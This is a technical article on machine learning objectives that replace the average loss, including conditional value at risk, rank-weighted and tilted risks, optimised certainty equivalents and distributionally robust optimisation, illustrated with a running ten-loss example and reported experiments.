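# Beyond expected risk minimisation: learning objectives that do not average the losses

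## Expected risk and what averaging assumes

In machine learning, a program uses data to choose a model, and somebody has to decide what makes one model better than another. Usually, a loss function gives every prediction a number that measures how bad it is, and the learner prefers the model with the smaller average loss. Most of the field's theory relies on this averaging. A growing literature replaces the average with alternatives such as the mean of the worst losses or the worst average among several groups. The reasons for doing so differ, and some of them conflict.

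### The standard set-up

An example $z$ is usually a pair: an input $x$, say a scanned digit, and the right answer $y$, the digit it shows. A model $h$ turns inputs into predictions. The model class $H$ is the set of models the learner may choose from, such as all straight lines, or all settings of the weights in a neural network. The loss $\ell(h; z)$ measures how badly $h$ does on $z$. For numerical predictions a common choice is the squared error $(y - h(x))^2$. For classification the simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Finally there is the data distribution $\mu$, which fixes how likely each example is to turn up. The expected risk of a model is its average loss over that distribution:

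$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mu}\, \ell(h; Z).$$

The textbook *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels* (2025) describes expected risk as the error over all possible input-output pairs, with more weight on the more likely pairs.

The learner doesn't know $\mu$ and has only a training sample $z_1, \dots, z_n$, so it computes the empirical risk, which is the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(h; z_i)$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model in $H$ that makes this average smallest. Vapnik (1999) points out in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that two much older methods are cases of ERM. Least squares is ERM with the squared error, and maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the data.

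We expect a small average loss on the sample to mean a small average loss on new data because we assume that the training examples are independent draws from $\mu$ and that the test examples come from the same $\mu$. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* includes this assumption in its description of the problem, where the inputs and their answers both come from a "fixed but unknown" distribution. Under this assumption, the empirical risk of any single model approaches its expected risk as the sample grows. This is not enough for ERM, which searches a whole class and may pick a model that did well on the sample only by chance. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that ERM is certain to approach the best risk in the class, as $n$ grows, only if the gap between empirical and expected risk closes for all models in the class at once.

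Even then the guarantee is a matter of probability. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, write the standard requirement on the chosen model $h_n$ as

$$P\{R(h_n) \le \inf_{h \in H} R(h) + \varepsilon\} \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the excess risk one will tolerate and $\delta$ is the allowance for an unlucky sample.

Vapnik's own demonstration was reading digits from United States mail. A five-layer network trained by ERM on 9,709 examples misread 5.1% of the 2,007 test digits, or about a hundred, while people misread roughly 2.5%. The network's error rate would be the same whether those mistakes were spread evenly across all writers or fell mostly on the few who cross their sevens.

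### Ten losses

Suppose two models are evaluated on the same ten examples. Model A has a loss of 1 on nine of them and 11 on the tenth, while Model B has a loss of 2.2 on all ten. The mean loss is 2.0 for A and 2.2 for B, so ERM selects A.

Every example has a weight of one tenth here, whatever it concerns, so a unit of loss on one example offsets a unit on any other. A's loss is lower than B's by 1.2 on each of nine examples, a total of 10.8, and higher by 8.8 on the tenth, so A has the lower average loss. Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2025) observe in *Aggregating Algorithm and Axiomatic Loss Aggregation* that summing the losses is a deliberate choice that makes every loss equally important. They give weather prediction as a case where one might not want this, because slight errors do no harm but a catastrophic error can mean that a warning system fails to issue a warning.

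Whether A is the right choice depends on the tenth example. If it is a real case of a rare kind, a user who cannot tolerate a loss of 11 has good reason to choose B and accept the slightly worse mean. If somebody typed the answer wrongly, the 11 measures A's distance from a typing error. The sensible comparison is then on the other nine examples, where A leads by 1.0 to 2.2, and the average over all ten has made A look worse than it is.

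We cannot tell from the losses alone which of these is true. Li (2021) makes the same point in *Tilted empirical risk minimization* with a toy regression, where one setting of the method fits a line that ignores the outlying points. Li notes that in some applications those points are minority samples that the line ought to fit.

The comparison also depends on how common the hard cases are. Suppose a fraction $p$ of future examples resemble the tenth. A's expected risk is then $1 + 10p$, while B's stays at 2.2, and the two are equal at $p = 0.12$. If $p$ rises from 10% to 13%, B becomes better than A on average, even without giving large losses extra weight.

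### Four settings that strain the average

Distribution shift occurs when test data come from a different distribution than the training data. For example, a hospital might train a diagnostic model on images from one scanner and then switch to another make. The training average may still be an excellent estimate of the expected risk on the old scanner's images, but the hospital now needs the expected risk on the new scanner's images. Even a small shift can matter. In the example with ten losses, a rise in hard cases from 10% to 13% reverses the ranking.

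Corruption is a change introduced between the process of interest and the recorded data. For example, a thermometer might log 999 whenever its sensor fails. If the true temperature was 19 degrees and the model predicted it perfectly, the squared error on that record is 980², or 960,400. Being one degree off on each of 960,400 correct readings would add the same total loss. A learner that minimises the average will therefore change the model a great deal to reduce the error on the corrupted record.

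With unequal groups, the trouble is in the weights. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the population and has average loss $R_g(h)$, then

$$R(h) = \sum_g p_g R_g(h),$$

and a group with a 5% share counts for 5%, however badly the model treats it. Holland and Tanabe cite a documented case, in which Samadi and colleagues examined principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data into fewer dimensions. The compressed data reproduced the records of people with little education much less accurately than those of others. Leaving sensitive attributes out of the data is no protection, because Holland and Tanabe also point to work in which the model that is best on average serves under-represented groups poorly even when the dataset contains no demographic information.

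A related problem arises when the data come from several sources. Suppose three hospitals pool their records to train one model that all three will use, and one of them contributes 90,000 records while the others contribute 5,000 each. ERM on the pooled data gives the first hospital 90% of the weight only because it had the largest archive. There are three distributions here instead of a single $\mu$, and somebody has to decide how much each should count. The learner may also be able to ask a particular hospital for more data, which is often not possible in the other settings.

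Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues say the same four settings led researchers to rethink expected risk. Shift, unequal groups and several sources are usually reasons to put more weight on large losses, or on the groups that suffer them, whereas corruption is a reason to put less weight on large losses. A dataset can have both kinds of problem, and a remedy for one may well make the other worse.

### Aggregating over examples or over groups

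An aggregation rule can act on the losses of single examples or on averages the learner has already taken within groups or sources. The ten losses illustrate the difference if the first eight examples belong to a large group and the last two to a small one. Model A's average loss is then 1 for the large group and 6 for the small one, while B's is 2.2 for both. Anyone who judges a model by its worst-off group will prefer B by a wide margin.

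If A's loss of 11 falls on one of the first eight examples instead, A's group averages become 2.25 and 1, so its worst group is almost level with B's. The sorted list of A's losses is unchanged, so a rule that uses only the sorted losses gives the same answer in both cases, whatever weights it applies. A rule over groups can distinguish the two cases, but it requires each example's group label, and it still averages within each group.

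Whether replacing the average changes anything also depends on the loss. A zero-one loss takes only two values, so its mean, the error rate, determines its whole distribution. Any criterion over examples that rises with the error rate therefore ranks models as the error rate does, and the learner gains nothing by replacing the average. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls this kind of coincidence "criterion collapse". It can also occur with the smoother losses that learners use in training in place of the zero-one loss, and Holland gives conditions under which criteria that always rise with the losses cannot avoid it. Groupwise error rates avoid the simple version of the problem, because two models with the same overall error rate can divide their mistakes between the groups very differently.

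### Changing the target or only the estimator

"Replacing the average" can mean changing the target or changing the estimator, and one can do either without the other. The target is the population quantity the learner wants to be small, and the estimator is what the learner computes from the sample to approximate it. In ERM, the target is the expected risk and the estimator is the sample average.

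Suppose hard cases make up 10% of the population and the target is the expected risk. Then A is the right choice. But a random sample of ten contains two or more hard cases about 26% of the time, and with two of them A's sample mean is 3.0, so ERM picks B. More data would fix this, and a better estimator might help. Neither would help someone who wants protection against a loss of 11, because with unlimited data ERM would always choose A.

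Heavy-tailed losses, where very large values are rare but not negligible, provide the clearest case of changing only the estimator. If we know only that the losses have a finite standard deviation $\sigma$, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of the sample mean over $n$ examples by $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$, with probability $1 - \delta$. Better estimators achieve a bound of $a\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ for a constant $a$. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.001$, the first bound is $\sigma$ and the second is about $0.083\,a\sigma$.

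One such estimator modifies the sample mean, which is the number $\theta$ with the smallest total squared distance to the observed losses. It replaces the square with a function that is roughly quadratic near zero and linear far out, so a single huge loss affects the estimate less. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi proposed in 2015 choosing the model with the smallest estimate of this kind. The guarantees they proved still concern expected risk.

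The new objective is harder to compute. Holland and Tanabe explain that evaluating it for even one model requires solving a minimisation problem, and the learner also has to minimise over models. They also observe that one could fix the scale of the robust function and aim to minimise its population value instead of the expected risk. The formula would be the same, but a model that does well on this new target need not have a small expected risk.

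So the kind of change is not clear from the formula alone. Trimming, which discards the largest losses before averaging, can be either kind. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction of the losses, usually changes the target. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions, usually does too.

### Where the average came from

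Judging by expectation is much older than machine learning, and so are doubts about it. In the St. Petersburg game of the early eighteenth century, a player's payout doubles with every toss of a coin until heads comes up. The expected payout is infinite, yet paying a large sum to play seems irrational. Daniel Bernoulli still took an expectation, but of the logarithm of the payout. In the twentieth century, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey certain axioms must act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

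The best defence of the average is probably that the expectation is the right summary if the loss already measures how much each outcome matters. On this view, a user who dreads a loss of 11 has chosen the wrong loss function. Squaring the ten losses gives means of 13 for A and 4.84 for B, so ERM now picks B. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues grant something close to this for the aggregations they study, which can be seen either as transforming the loss or as changing how it is added up.

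This defence does not cover the worst of several group averages, which depends on how the examples are grouped. Rescaling individual losses cannot capture that grouping. Holland and Tanabe's open questions include when a learning problem with an unusual criterion reduces to an ordinary one with a different loss.

The statistician Abraham Wald brought expected loss into statistics in a 1939 paper. According to Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, the paper already contained all the main concepts of decision theory, including loss and risk functions, though not always under those names. It also contained a rule that does not average, which was to minimise the maximum risk (Harold Freeman, *Abraham Wald*, International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008).

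*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) treats the loss as what the statistician suffers for making a given decision when a given distribution is the true one. This is closer to what learning theorists now call a model's expected risk than to what they call loss. Wald's "risk" averages this loss again over the possible training samples. Wald then takes the maximum of this risk over the distributions that might be true, so the worst case over distributions is as old in this field as expected loss.

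Vapnik later defined the "general setting of the learning problem" as minimising expected loss, for any loss function. An influential 1992 model by David Haussler spread this formulation among computer scientists, and the standard textbooks then adopted it.

Holland and Tanabe's survey reopens the question by treating the loss of a model on a random test example as a random variable, of which the mean is one property among many. The median is another, and so is the variance. A designer picks a criterion $C_\mu$, which turns the loss distribution into a number, and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of acceptable values, and then asks that

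$$P\{C_\mu(h_n) \in \mathcal{C}\} \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If $C_\mu$ is the expectation and $\mathcal{C}$ contains every value up to $\inf_{h \in H} R(h) + \varepsilon$, we recover the classical requirement. $\mathcal{C}$ can also be, for instance, an interval around a threshold, in which case performance must be predictable as well as good.

The formulation does not supply a way to choose $C_\mu$. Holland and Tanabe acknowledge that the best criterion for a given problem is often subjective and hard to quantify. They judged methods for drawing that criterion out of the people concerned, known as metric elicitation, to be still in their infancy.

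## Tail averages, rank weights and exponential tilting

A designer who cannot elicit the right criterion can still choose from a few standard ones that give large losses more weight than the mean does. These criteria need only the losses on a single sample, with no group labels or guess about how the data will change. The weight on a loss depends on its rank in some of these criteria and on its size in others.

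### The mean of the worst losses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at fraction $a$ is the mean of the worst fraction $a$ of the losses. With the ten losses from the earlier example and $a = 0.2$, this is the mean of the two largest, which is 6.0 for model A (nine losses of 1 and one of 11) and 2.2 for model B (all losses 2.2). Minimising CVaR therefore selects B, whereas ERM selected A. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at $a = 1$ and the largest loss at $a = 0.1$. Between these fractions, A's CVaR is $1 + 1/a$ and B's stays at 2.2, so B has the lower CVaR at any fraction below five sixths.

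Risk measures of this kind came from finance, where they helped work out how much banks and insurers should hold in reserve, and later spread to engineering and machine learning. CVaR is also called superquantile, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk and expected shortfall (Royset, 2024, *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*). Its best-known alternative is value at risk (VaR), the loss at which the worst fraction begins. For model A at $a = 0.2$, VaR is 1, and it would still be 1 if the loss of 11 were 1,100.

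Some texts define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss reaches VaR. This equals the tail mean for continuous distributions, but it may not on a finite sample. All of A's losses reach its VaR of 1, so the conditional mean is 2.0. If we count only losses strictly above 1, it is 11, whereas the tail mean is 6.0. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, therefore distinguishes the two definitions and builds on the tail mean.

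### Finding the tail with a threshold

For one fixed model we can sort the losses and average the largest. A learner has to minimise the result over many models, though, and the worst examples change as the model does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that removes the sorting:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(h) = \min_{\lambda} \left\{ \lambda + \frac{1}{a}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h; Z) - \lambda]_+ \right\}.$$

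Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a threshold.

As $\lambda$ rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at a rate equal to the share of losses above $\lambda$, divided by $a$. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction $a$ of the losses lie above $\lambda$ and rises once fewer do, so the minimum is at VaR. There, the second term is the average excess over $\lambda$ within the worst fraction $a$ of losses, and adding $\lambda$ gives the tail mean. For model A at $a = 0.2$, a threshold of 0 gives 10, a threshold of 1 gives the minimum, $1 + 5 \times 1 = 6$, and a threshold of 2 gives 6.5.

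The original proof assumed a continuous loss distribution. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete distributions, including the empirical distribution of any finite sample.

The formula also shows that CVaR keeps convex losses convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and such a function has no local minimum that is worse than its global one. Suppose the loss is convex in the model's parameters. Then:

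1. $\ell(h; z) - \lambda$ is convex in the parameters and $\lambda$ together, because subtracting a linear term changes nothing.
2. $[x]_+$ is convex and never decreases, so applying it preserves convexity.
3. Averaging over examples and adding $\lambda$ preserve it too.
4. Minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables leaves a convex function of the rest.

Linear regression with squared error stays convex when we replace the mean of the losses with their CVaR. If the losses are linear in the decision, as with portfolio returns, the sample version is a linear programme with an extra variable for each loss's excess over the threshold.

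Rockafellar and Uryasev tested their method on a mix of the S&P 500, long-term government bonds and small-company stocks. They modelled the returns as normally distributed so that they could check the result against a known answer. With normal returns and the expected return held at its required minimum, the CVaR of a portfolio (for $a$ up to one half) is a constant plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so the portfolio with the smallest CVaR is also the one with the smallest variance. The two criteria select different portfolios only when the loss distributions differ in shape.

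### Training on the top k losses

On a sample of $n$ examples, CVaR at $a = k/n$ is the average of the $k$ largest losses. In *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017) proposed this as a training objective and derived a simple algorithm from the threshold formula. At each step the learner draws one example at random and compares its loss with the current threshold $\lambda$. If the loss is larger, the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on that example and raises $\lambda$ by $\eta(1 - k/n)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Otherwise the model stays the same and $\lambda$ drops by $\eta k/n$. The changes to $\lambda$ cancel on average when a fraction $k/n$ of the losses exceed it.

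Fan and colleagues illustrated the effect by training a linear classifier on 200 points in the plane. Minimising the average loss produced a classifier that fitted the bulk of the data but misclassified a small cluster of one class, while minimising the largest loss shifted the classifier towards outliers. With $k = 10$, the classifier was closer to the best linear classifier than either of these two.

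However, the tail cannot be arbitrarily small. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of examples, and the learner minimises the mean loss over only the worst 5%. We can scale a typical training loss so that it is 1 for a score of zero, exactly on the boundary between the classes, and at least 1 for a wrong answer. For any classifier that gives every example a nonzero score, the worst 5% are then all mistakes, so the tail mean is at least 1. A model that gives every example a score of zero has a tail mean of exactly 1, so it does at least as well without predicting any labels.

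Fan and colleagues formalised and proved this for the limit of unlimited data and unrestricted models. Under mild conditions, the objective is guaranteed to find the best classifier only if $k/n$ is at least the unavoidable error rate. It is guaranteed to do so if $k/n$ exceeds the smallest attainable expected training loss, which for the hinge loss of support vector machines is twice the unavoidable error rate, or 20% in the example.

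Evaluating the criterion takes little compute. In *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time*, Agrawal, Doko and colleagues (2026) find VaR by picking a random loss, splitting the others into smaller, equal and larger ones, and then searching only the part that contains the threshold. The expected time is proportional to $n$, and they also compute CVaR in linear time. On large inputs, their algorithms ran about ten times as fast as the usual ones, which sort all the losses first.

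### Weights on ranks

CVaR at fraction 0.2 counts the worst two of ten losses equally and ignores the other eight. For a more gradual rule, we can sort the losses as $\ell_{(1)} \le \dots \le \ell_{(n)}$ and take

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell_{(i)}.$$

Acerbi calls this a spectral risk measure if the weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and never decrease as the losses grow. Acerbi proved that the measure is coherent, meaning it obeys a standard set of axioms from finance, if and only if the weights meet these conditions.

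Half the mean plus half of CVaR at fraction 0.2 gives each of the eight smallest of ten losses a weight of 0.05 and each of the two largest a weight of 0.30. The result is 4.0 for model A and 2.2 for model B. Conversely, we can build any non-decreasing list of weights by stacking flat blocks that each correspond to CVaR at some fraction. Every spectral risk measure is therefore a mixture of CVaRs, and it is convex because they are.

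The theory does not single out one such set of rank weights as the right one. Acerbi treats the weights as a way for investors to express their own aversion to risk.

If the weights decrease anywhere, convexity can fail. Suppose there are two training examples and all the weight is on the smaller loss. One model has losses 0 and 2 and another has 2 and 0, so both score 0. If the losses change linearly between the two models, the one halfway has losses 1 and 1 and scores 1. The objective has a hump between the two models, and a learner that starts on one side of it will not find a better model on the other.

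VaR has this problem because it puts all its weight on a single rank. On a sample it is the $k$-th largest loss, which Fan and colleagues write as $k$ times the average of the top $k$ minus $k - 1$ times the average of the top $k - 1$. Each term is convex, but their difference generally isn't. *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, notes that the average of the top $k$ is a common substitute, since it is convex and never smaller than the $k$-th largest loss. Trimming can lose convexity too, because it gives the largest losses no weight.

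Ranks also bias the score when a model is trained on small random batches, as most large models are. In a batch of one, the worst fifth is whichever example was drawn, so model A's score averaged over many draws is 2.0, its mean, instead of 6.0. The threshold formula avoids this bias for CVaR because, with $\lambda$ fixed, it is an ordinary average over examples.

General spectral measures need more elaborate algorithms. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (2022) introduced one whose remaining error shrank by a roughly constant factor per step on benchmark datasets. *SOREL* (Ge and Jiang, 2024) proved convergence for the spectral risk objective itself. Earlier methods often added a smoothing term, so any guarantee applied to a slightly different objective.

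### Exponential tilting

Under a rank rule, the largest loss has the same weight whether it is 11 or 1,100. Alternatively, the weight can grow with the loss itself, say by a factor of $e^t$ for every extra unit:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{t \ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{t \ell_j}}.$$

We want an objective whose gradient is the average of the individual gradients with these weights, $\sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i$. The sum $\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}$ has gradient $t \sum_i e^{t\ell_i} \nabla \ell_i$, so its logarithm has gradient $t \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i$. Dividing the logarithm by $t$ gives what we want. If we also divide the sum by $n$, equal losses return their common value, and the result is the tilted risk:

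$$R_t(h) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t\, \ell(h; z_i)} \right).$$

At $t = 1$ the tilted risk is about 8.70 for model A and 2.2 for B, so it also reverses ERM's choice. A's loss of 11 has 99.96% of the weight. At $t = 0.1$ that loss has only 23% of the weight, but A's tilted risk is 2.59, so B still has the lower risk. The two models have equal tilted risk at a $t$ of about 0.04.

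For positive $t$, the sum of exponentials lies between $e^{tM}$ and $n e^{tM}$, where $M$ is the largest loss. Taking logarithms gives

$$M - \frac{\log n}{t} \le R_t(h) \le M,$$

so the tilted risk approaches the largest loss as $t$ grows. For A at $t = 1$ the lower bound is $11 - 2.30$, which is already accurate to two decimals. As $t$ approaches 0 the tilted risk approaches the mean, and for small $t$ it is roughly the mean plus $t/2$ times the variance of the losses. When $t$ goes to minus infinity, the limit is the smallest loss, and negative values of $t$ in general play large losses down.

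Optimisation researchers were using the formula to smooth a maximum by 1972, and its population version is known in finance as entropic risk. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023) developed it into a general training method in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, which expands on the 2021 paper that contained the toy regression. They showed that with positive $t$ the objective is strongly convex whenever the individual losses are. However, its curvature can grow in proportion to $t$, so gradient descent has to take smaller steps.

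Changing the units of the loss can change how the tilted risk ranks models, but not how CVaR ranks them. Doubling every loss doubles CVaR. But $R_t$ of the doubled losses is twice $R_{2t}$ of the original ones, so the tilted risk now ranks models as it would have with $2t$ in place of $t$. A value of $t$ that works on one dataset may therefore not work on another.

The two criteria are still related, because $R_t + \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{a}$ bounds CVaR at fraction $a$ from above for every positive $t$. The bound can be loose. For model A at $a = 0.2$, even the best choice of $t$ gives a bound of about 9.65, while the CVaR is 6.0.

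### Optimised certainty equivalents

CVaR and positive tilt both belong to a family that Ben‐Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old‐New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, had first described in 1986, the optimised certainty equivalents. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, write it for losses as

$$\mathrm{OCE}_\varphi(h) = \min_{\lambda} \left\{ \lambda + \mathbb{E}\, \varphi(\ell(h; Z) - \lambda) \right\},$$

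where $\varphi$ is convex, never decreases, equals 0 at 0 and has slope 1 there. (If it has a corner at 0, a slope of 1 must fit between the slopes on either side.) The function $\varphi$ sets the price of landing above or below the anchor $\lambda$.

| $\varphi(x)$ | Best $\lambda$ | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | any value | mean |
| $[x]_+ / a$ | VaR | CVaR at fraction $a$ |
| $(e^{tx} - 1)/t$, with $t > 0$ | the tilted risk | tilted risk |
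| $x + c x^2$, with $c > 0$ | the mean | mean plus $c$ times variance |

For the third row, setting the derivative in $\lambda$ to zero gives $e^{t\lambda} = \mathbb{E}\, e^{t\ell}$, so $\lambda$ is the tilted risk, and the second term vanishes at that value. The four-step argument for convexity works for the whole family because it uses only the fact that $[x]_+$ is convex and never decreases.

The last row does not quite fit, because the function $x + cx^2$ decreases for $x$ below $-1/(2c)$. This can produce odd rankings. Model A has mean 2 and variance 9, so it scores $2 + 9c$. A model with a loss of 11 on all ten examples scores 11. When $c$ is above 1, the criterion ranks that model ahead of A, although A has a lower loss on nine examples and the same loss on the tenth.

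Penalising the variance can still be useful in practice. When Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on the image dataset CIFAR-10, penalising the variance of the losses in each batch worked better than minimising their CVaR.

The family contains some spectral measures but not all of them. For example, an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.2 belongs to both, with a $\varphi$ whose slope is 3 above zero and 0.5 below. Spectral measures whose weights have more steps need a separate threshold for each step.

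### Experiments with positive tilt

Li and colleagues tried positive tilts on five problems. In three of them, they tilted the average losses of groups, devices or tasks instead of the losses of single examples, which makes the method there a softened version of minimising the worst group's loss.

They first revisited the unfair data compression that Samadi and colleagues had documented, using credit records of people with high and low education. At $t = 200$ the two groups' losses were almost identical, matching the solution Samadi and colleagues obtained by minimising the worse of the two. The gap narrowed less at $t = 10$. Tilting needed only gradient steps, whereas the earlier method used semidefinite programming, which scales poorly with the data's dimension.

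The second problem was federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The data came from 23 sensors that classified vehicles. The standard method, FedAvg, reached an average test accuracy of 85.3% but only 42.1% on the worst tenth of the devices. With $t = 0.1$ the average was still 85.3%, and accuracy on the worst tenth rose to 70.7%, compared with 70.4% for q-FFL, a method designed specifically for this problem. The average stayed the same partly because of how Li and colleagues chose $t$. They tried eight values from 0.1 to 200 on validation data, excluded those that reduced mean performance, and kept the one with the fairest results.

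In the third problem, a model trained on 5,000 sine-curve tasks had to adapt to new curves from a few points each. The usual method, MAML, had a mean error of 1.23 and an error of 5.16 on the worst tenth of the tasks. A variant that minimises the worst task's loss reduced the error on the worst tenth to 4.85, with a mean of 1.25. Tilting at $t = 2$ had the lowest error on both measures, with 4.29 on the worst tenth and a mean of 1.14. Li and colleagues attribute the worst-task variant's weaker results to the difficulty of optimising a maximum over so many tasks.

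For the fourth, they trained a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s when one digit was much rarer than the other. Tilting with $t = 100$ matched or beat several reweighting methods, including one that requires a balanced validation set and three gradient computations per update.

The last problem used a dataset on HIV-1 with about four common examples to each rare one, and here Li and colleagues compared tilting with CVaR directly. The test accuracies were:

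| Method | Rare class | Common class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.822 | 0.966 | 0.934 |
| CVaR | 0.844 | 0.964 | 0.937 |
| Tilt, $t = 0.1$ | 0.840 | 0.964 | 0.937 |
| ERM with a shifted cut-off | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Tilt, $t = 50$ | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.924 |

CVaR and the mild tilt gained about 0.02 on the rare class, and each figure has a standard error of around 0.01. The strong tilt gained almost 0.1 but did somewhat worse on the common class. Most of that gain was possible without a new objective. Li and colleagues also took the ERM model and lowered the score at which it assigns an example to a class, until its validation accuracy on the rare class matched that of the strong tilt. On the test data, the adjusted model was less than one percentage point behind the strong tilt on the common class and overall.

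Label noise removed most of the benefit of emphasising large losses. When Li and colleagues reduced the rare class to one example in twenty, CVaR raised its accuracy from ERM's 0.503 to 0.621. After they randomly reshuffled 30% of the labels, accuracy was 0.240 with ERM and 0.252 with CVaR. A distributionally robust method that had matched CVaR on the clean data fell to 0.051.

Across all the case studies, training took at most two to three times as long as ERM, but the convergence guarantees for the version that trains on small random batches can deteriorate exponentially as $t$ grows. Li and colleagues saw no such deterioration in the compression experiment and suspect that the exponential dependence comes from their method of proof.

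These guarantees concern how quickly the algorithm minimises the objective on the training sample, so performance on new data needs a separate argument. Lee and colleagues had already given one for the optimised certainty equivalents, which include positive tilt. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, added bounds for negative tilt that hold even when the losses are unbounded, and used them to select $t$ from the data.

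## Worst-case average over nearby distributions

CVaR and positive tilting give large losses more weight without requiring the designer to decide which future data the model needs protection against. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the designer makes that decision by specifying an ambiguity set of distributions that the test data might come from, and the learner minimises the largest expected loss over the set. The two approaches overlap a good deal, because CVaR is itself the largest expected loss over a particular set of distributions.

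### A game against an opponent

We can describe DRO as a game. The learner picks a model $h$. An opponent who knows $h$ then picks the distribution $Q$ in the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ that makes the expected loss largest. The learner therefore solves

$$\min_{h \in H}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\, \ell(h; Z).$$

The opponent is only a device for computing a guarantee. If the test data come from any distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, the model's expected loss on them is at most the value of the game. The guarantee does not cover distributions outside $\mathcal{Q}$.

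Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2022) illustrates it with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify this, because either red or black must have a probability of at least one half there. But the preference makes sense for someone who judges each bet by the worst possible composition of the urn. A bet on the first urn is then worth $50, and a bet on the second is worth nothing, because the set of possible compositions is large enough to include an urn with no balls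 of the chosen colour.

### Reweighting examples or moving them

The usual ambiguity set is a ball of all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution $\mu$. The definition of distance determines which shifts the ball contains.

An f-divergence measures distance through the weight ratio $r(z)$, which is how many times more likely $z$ is under $Q$ than under $\mu$. The designer picks a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ and computes

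$$D_f(Q \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mu}\, f(r(Z)).$$

Taking $f(r) = \frac{1}{2}(r-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence, and $f(r) = r \log r - r + 1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In a sample of $n$ examples, each starts with weight $1/n$, and the opponent multiplies these weights by ratios that average 1.

In the example with ten losses, model A has nine losses of 1 and one of 11, while model B has a loss of 2.2 on every example. Raising the share of hard cases from 10% to 13% made B better than A. This shift multiplies the weight on hard cases by 1.3 and the weight on the rest by 0.967, so the chi-square divergence is only 0.005. At that radius, the opponent can raise A's expected loss from 2.0 to 2.3 but cannot change B's.

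However, the opponent cannot give weight to anything that never occurs under $\mu$. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner whose images are all slightly brighter. If no new image matches an old one pixel for pixel, the new distribution lies outside every f-divergence ball around $\mu$.

A Wasserstein ball can contain it. The opponent now moves probability from one place to another, and the distance between two distributions is the smallest average cost of turning one into the other. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses the cost

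$$\|x - x'\| + \kappa\, \mathbf{1}\{y \neq y'\},$$

so the opponent pays for the distance an input moves and a fixed price $\kappa$ for changing its label. Brightening every image a little is cheap. Changing the mix of cases can be expensive, since 3% of the probability must travel all the way from easy cases to hard ones.

The two kinds of ball also penalise different weaknesses in a model. Reweighting the examples can raise the expected loss only if some examples have larger losses than others, so it cannot raise model B's. Moving the examples can raise the loss of any model that is sensitive to small changes in its input. If moving an example by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$, a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ adds at most $Lr$ to the expected loss. We cannot infer anything about $L$ from B's ten equal losses, so B could still be the more sensitive model.

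*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) uses f-divergences partly because Wasserstein problems have computationally tractable reformulations only under restrictive conditions.

### Coherent risk measures

DRO has a close connection with the axioms for risk measures that Artzner and colleagues proposed for finance in 1999. Let $X$ and $Y$ be losses that depend on the same random example. A risk measure $\mathcal{R}$ is coherent if it is:

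- monotone: if $X \le Y$ on every example, then $\mathcal{R}(X) \le \mathcal{R}(Y)$;
- translation equivariant: $\mathcal{R}(X + c) = \mathcal{R}(X) + c$ for any constant $c$;
- positively homogeneous: $\mathcal{R}(\lambda X) = \lambda \mathcal{R}(X)$ for $\lambda > 0$;
- subadditive: $\mathcal{R}(X + Y) \le \mathcal{R}(X) + \mathcal{R}(Y)$.

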